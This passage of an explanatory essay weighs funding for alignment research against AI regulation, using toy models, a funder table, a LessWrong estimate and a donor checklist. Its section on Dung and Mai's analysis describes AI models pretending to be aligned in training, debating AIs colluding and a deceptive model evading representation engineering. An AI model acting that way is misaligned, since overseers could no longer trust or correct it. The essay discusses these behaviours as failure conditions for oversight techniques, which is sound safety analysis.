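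This also answers part of the earlier question about the foundation with $10 million, which learned that a larger donor had put $100 million into alignment research. Suppose research and a particular rule are related as in Case 3. Before any spending, a unit spent on either research or a campaign for the rule would have removed 10.7 points of risk. After eight units of research, another unit removes 1.8 points if spent on research and 4.1 if spent on the campaign. The news therefore weakens the case for both, but more so for research. A foundation choosing between the two should move toward the campaign, although they are substitutes. But because the campaign now removes less risk per unit than before, a foundation choosing between it and malaria nets should move toward the nets.

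The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving money, lists what the main philanthropic funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. Some of its largest entries are:

| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | nothing | $250 million |
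| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |

Many of these figures are best guesses from public information. They show that the field is growing fast, but they don't separate technical research from policy work, so they don't show which is scarcer. One fund on the list, SFF, supports both. Its main donor, Jaan Tallinn, wants to fund efforts to restrict AI, such as speed limits and liability laws, and technical work, such as safety controls built into hardware.

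A donor also has to consider what the large funders would do anyway. If a small donor pays for a project that Coefficient Giving would otherwise have supported, the project gains nothing, and the gift's effect is whatever Coefficient Giving does with the money it saves. On timing, Coefficient Giving argues that money today is worth more to organizations than money in two years, because they need time to hire and plan.

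### Comparing more researchers with more time

A rough estimate posted on the forum LessWrong in 2024 tried to compare the two policies directly. It assumed that progress in alignment is

A = T√N,

where T is the time before superintelligence and N is the number of trained researchers. Twice as much time doubles progress, but twice as many researchers raise it by only about 41 percent. The reasoning is that some work just takes time, though a larger group is somewhat more likely to stumble on a new idea.

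The author then supposed that regulation doubled the time and that the longer period also allowed the number of researchers to double. Progress would be 2√2 (about 2.8) times as high. Without any delay, the same progress would take eight times as many researchers. The author put safety spending at up to $0.2 billion a year, and eight times that would be $1.6 billion. A delay might have to last ten years and cost AI companies $5,000 billion in expected value. The author supported both but concluded that funding might be easier to ask for.

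In this formula, time and researchers are complements, because doubling the time doubles what each additional researcher adds. But the formula measures progress, not risk. Time and researchers can become substitutes in reducing risk once research has removed most of the danger, as in the toy model of delay.

The comparison overstates the benefit of delay in one respect, because it counts a doubling of researchers as an effect of regulation even though someone has to pay them. Employing twice as many people for twice as long quadruples the payroll. Delay alone would only double progress, and funders could match that with four times as many researchers instead of eight.

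The result also depends on the square root, which was the author's guess. Matching a doubling of time would take only about 2.4 times as many researchers if progress grew with N^0.8, but about ten times as many if it grew with N^0.3.

Comparing $1.6 billion with $5,000 billion isn't quite fair either, because companies would bear most of the cost of a delay, while a donor who wants one needs to know what it would cost to persuade a government. The author later suggested that getting a government to spend $1 might be as hard as getting it to give up $10 to $100 of future economic value. If that guess is right, getting the delay would be as hard as getting $50 billion to $500 billion of government spending. The additional research would still be much cheaper, at about $14 billion over ten years. One commenter objected that money for research and support for regulation come from different pools,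 so the comparison is mainly useful to people deciding what to campaign for.

The spending figures are now badly out of date. The 2026 estimates in the *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $1.8 billion, including some double counting, so private donors alone have roughly reached the post's target. If the number of researchers had grown as fast as the money, the formula would give about three times as much progress per year. Their number has probably grown more slowly, because some of the money pays for higher salaries and more computing power.

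Spending on AI itself has also grown. The post put infrastructure spending by four big technology companies at $235 billion a year. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to about $740 billion this year. Safety funding has grown faster, from less than 0.1% of that spending to about 0.25%.

The estimate of ten years until superintelligence may be the most important number to update, because under the formula, a one-year delay is worth more when less time is left. If superintelligence is ten years away, a one-year delay adds 10 percent to the available time, and funders could match it with 21 percent more researchers. If it is two years away, the same delay adds 50 percent, and matching it would take more than twice as many researchers. Training that many people could take most of the two years.

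### When spreading effort protects against being wrong

*Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (Brainard, 1967) showed that a government unsure how well its policies work should generally use all of them, even if it has only one target. The toy warming example shows why. Warming would reach 3 degrees without any policy, harm is warming squared, and we can use two units of policy. Suppose each unit of either policy is equally likely to lower the temperature by 0.5 or 1.5 degrees.

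If both units go to one policy, warming ends at either 0 or 2 degrees, and the average harm is 2. If each policy gets one unit and their errors are independent, both fall short only a quarter of the time, and the average harm falls to 1.5. This is a reason to use both policies even though they are perfect substitutes for cooling. If the two policies always fall short together, the average harm is again 2, and splitting the units has no benefit.

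Spreading resources across policies is less clearly useful against a single catastrophe. Suppose only one of two policies works, each is equally likely to be the right one, and each unit spent on the right one removes one point of risk. Spending ten units on one policy removes either ten points or none, while an even split always removes five, so the average risk is the same. Splitting lowers the average only if returns diminish. For example, if x units on the right policy remove 3√x points, an even split removes 6.7 points, while spending everything on one policy removes 4.7 on average. If a policy needs eight units to work at all, an even split removes no risk.

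*Where I am donating in 2024*, by an individual donor comparing technical research with policy, notes that experts can't seem to agree on which alignment research is most promising. This disagreement is a reason for a small donor to expect less from any one project, but not to split the gift, because other donors are already funding the alternatives.

Alignment research and regulation can also fail together. If AI advances much faster than expected, researchers and legislators both run out of time. Both policies may also lose funding at once. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the head of Coefficient Giving expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, as Anthropic has since done. Stan calls independent scrutiny of AI companies "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A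 crash in AI shares could cut funding for both policies, though it might also slow AI development and make them less urgent.

A strict rule could cause such a fall by making AI companies less profitable, which would leave their shareholders with less to donate to alignment research. The rule and the research could then compete for money even if they were complements in reducing risk and no donor chose between them.

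### Shared failures among alignment techniques

AI developers increasingly rely on several alignment techniques at once, hoping that if one fails another will hold. This helps much less if the techniques fail in the same conditions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines seven techniques and seven conditions in which techniques might fail.

Dung and Mai found that the cheapest techniques share most of their weaknesses. These techniques rely on human raters, other AIs or a weaker supervisor to judge a model's output during training. All of them could fail if the model pretends to be aligned, if judging a task is hardly easier than doing it, or if the model behaves well in training but generalizes badly to new situations.

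Two techniques have fewer of these weaknesses but a high alignment tax. "Scientist AI" would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, but would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. In iterated amplification, people break hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs and use the results to train a stronger one. This takes a lot of human labor.

Dung and Mai see a more affordable option in combining two other techniques, debate and representation engineering. In debate, two AIs argue before a judge, which could expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned, but the debaters might collude. Representation engineering finds and changes how a model encodes concepts such as honesty. It isn't vulnerable to collusion, but a deceptive model might evade it. Together the two techniques cover almost every condition on the list. The exception is poor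 generalization, which could affect both.

They conclude that funders should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one with familiar weaknesses. Suppose an existing technique fails 10 percent of the time. Adding one that fails 5 percent of the time, but only when the first also fails, leaves a 5 percent chance that both fail. Adding an independent technique that fails 30 percent of the time reduces that chance to 3 percent.

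Companies already use the cheap alignment techniques, so a rule requiring them would add little. Companies are unlikely to pay for Scientist AI while they are racing, and Dung and Mai think political action is central to making developers willing and able to bear such costs. They suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to pursue the expensive techniques. A funder who expects strong rules or public projects therefore has more reason to support expensive techniques, while one who expects neither has more reason to support debate and representation engineering. Rules that slow development could also complement most of the techniques, which could fail if capabilities jump suddenly.

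Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory. It rests on their reading of the literature, and it records whether a technique is vulnerable to a condition without estimating how likely the condition is. Some entries are also debatable. For example, their table marks iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but their text says it may be prone to both. The analysis is more useful for asking which techniques fail together than for ranking them.

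### A checklist

1. List the inputs each policy needs. Note which ones could move between the policies and which is scarcest.
2. Estimate what other funders will have done by the time your contribution takes effect, including what they would do without you.
3. Work out whether the policies are substitutes or complements at those levels.
4. Compare how much risk the next unit would remove if you spent it on each policy. Allow for how companies, governments and voters might respond.
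5. If your contribution is small, spend all of it on the better policy. If it is large, continue until the other policy becomes the better one, then check whether spending everything on one would do more.
6. Ask what could make both policies fail at once, and whether some of the money would do more good there.
7. Repeat the comparison when other funders change their plans or new evidence arrives.
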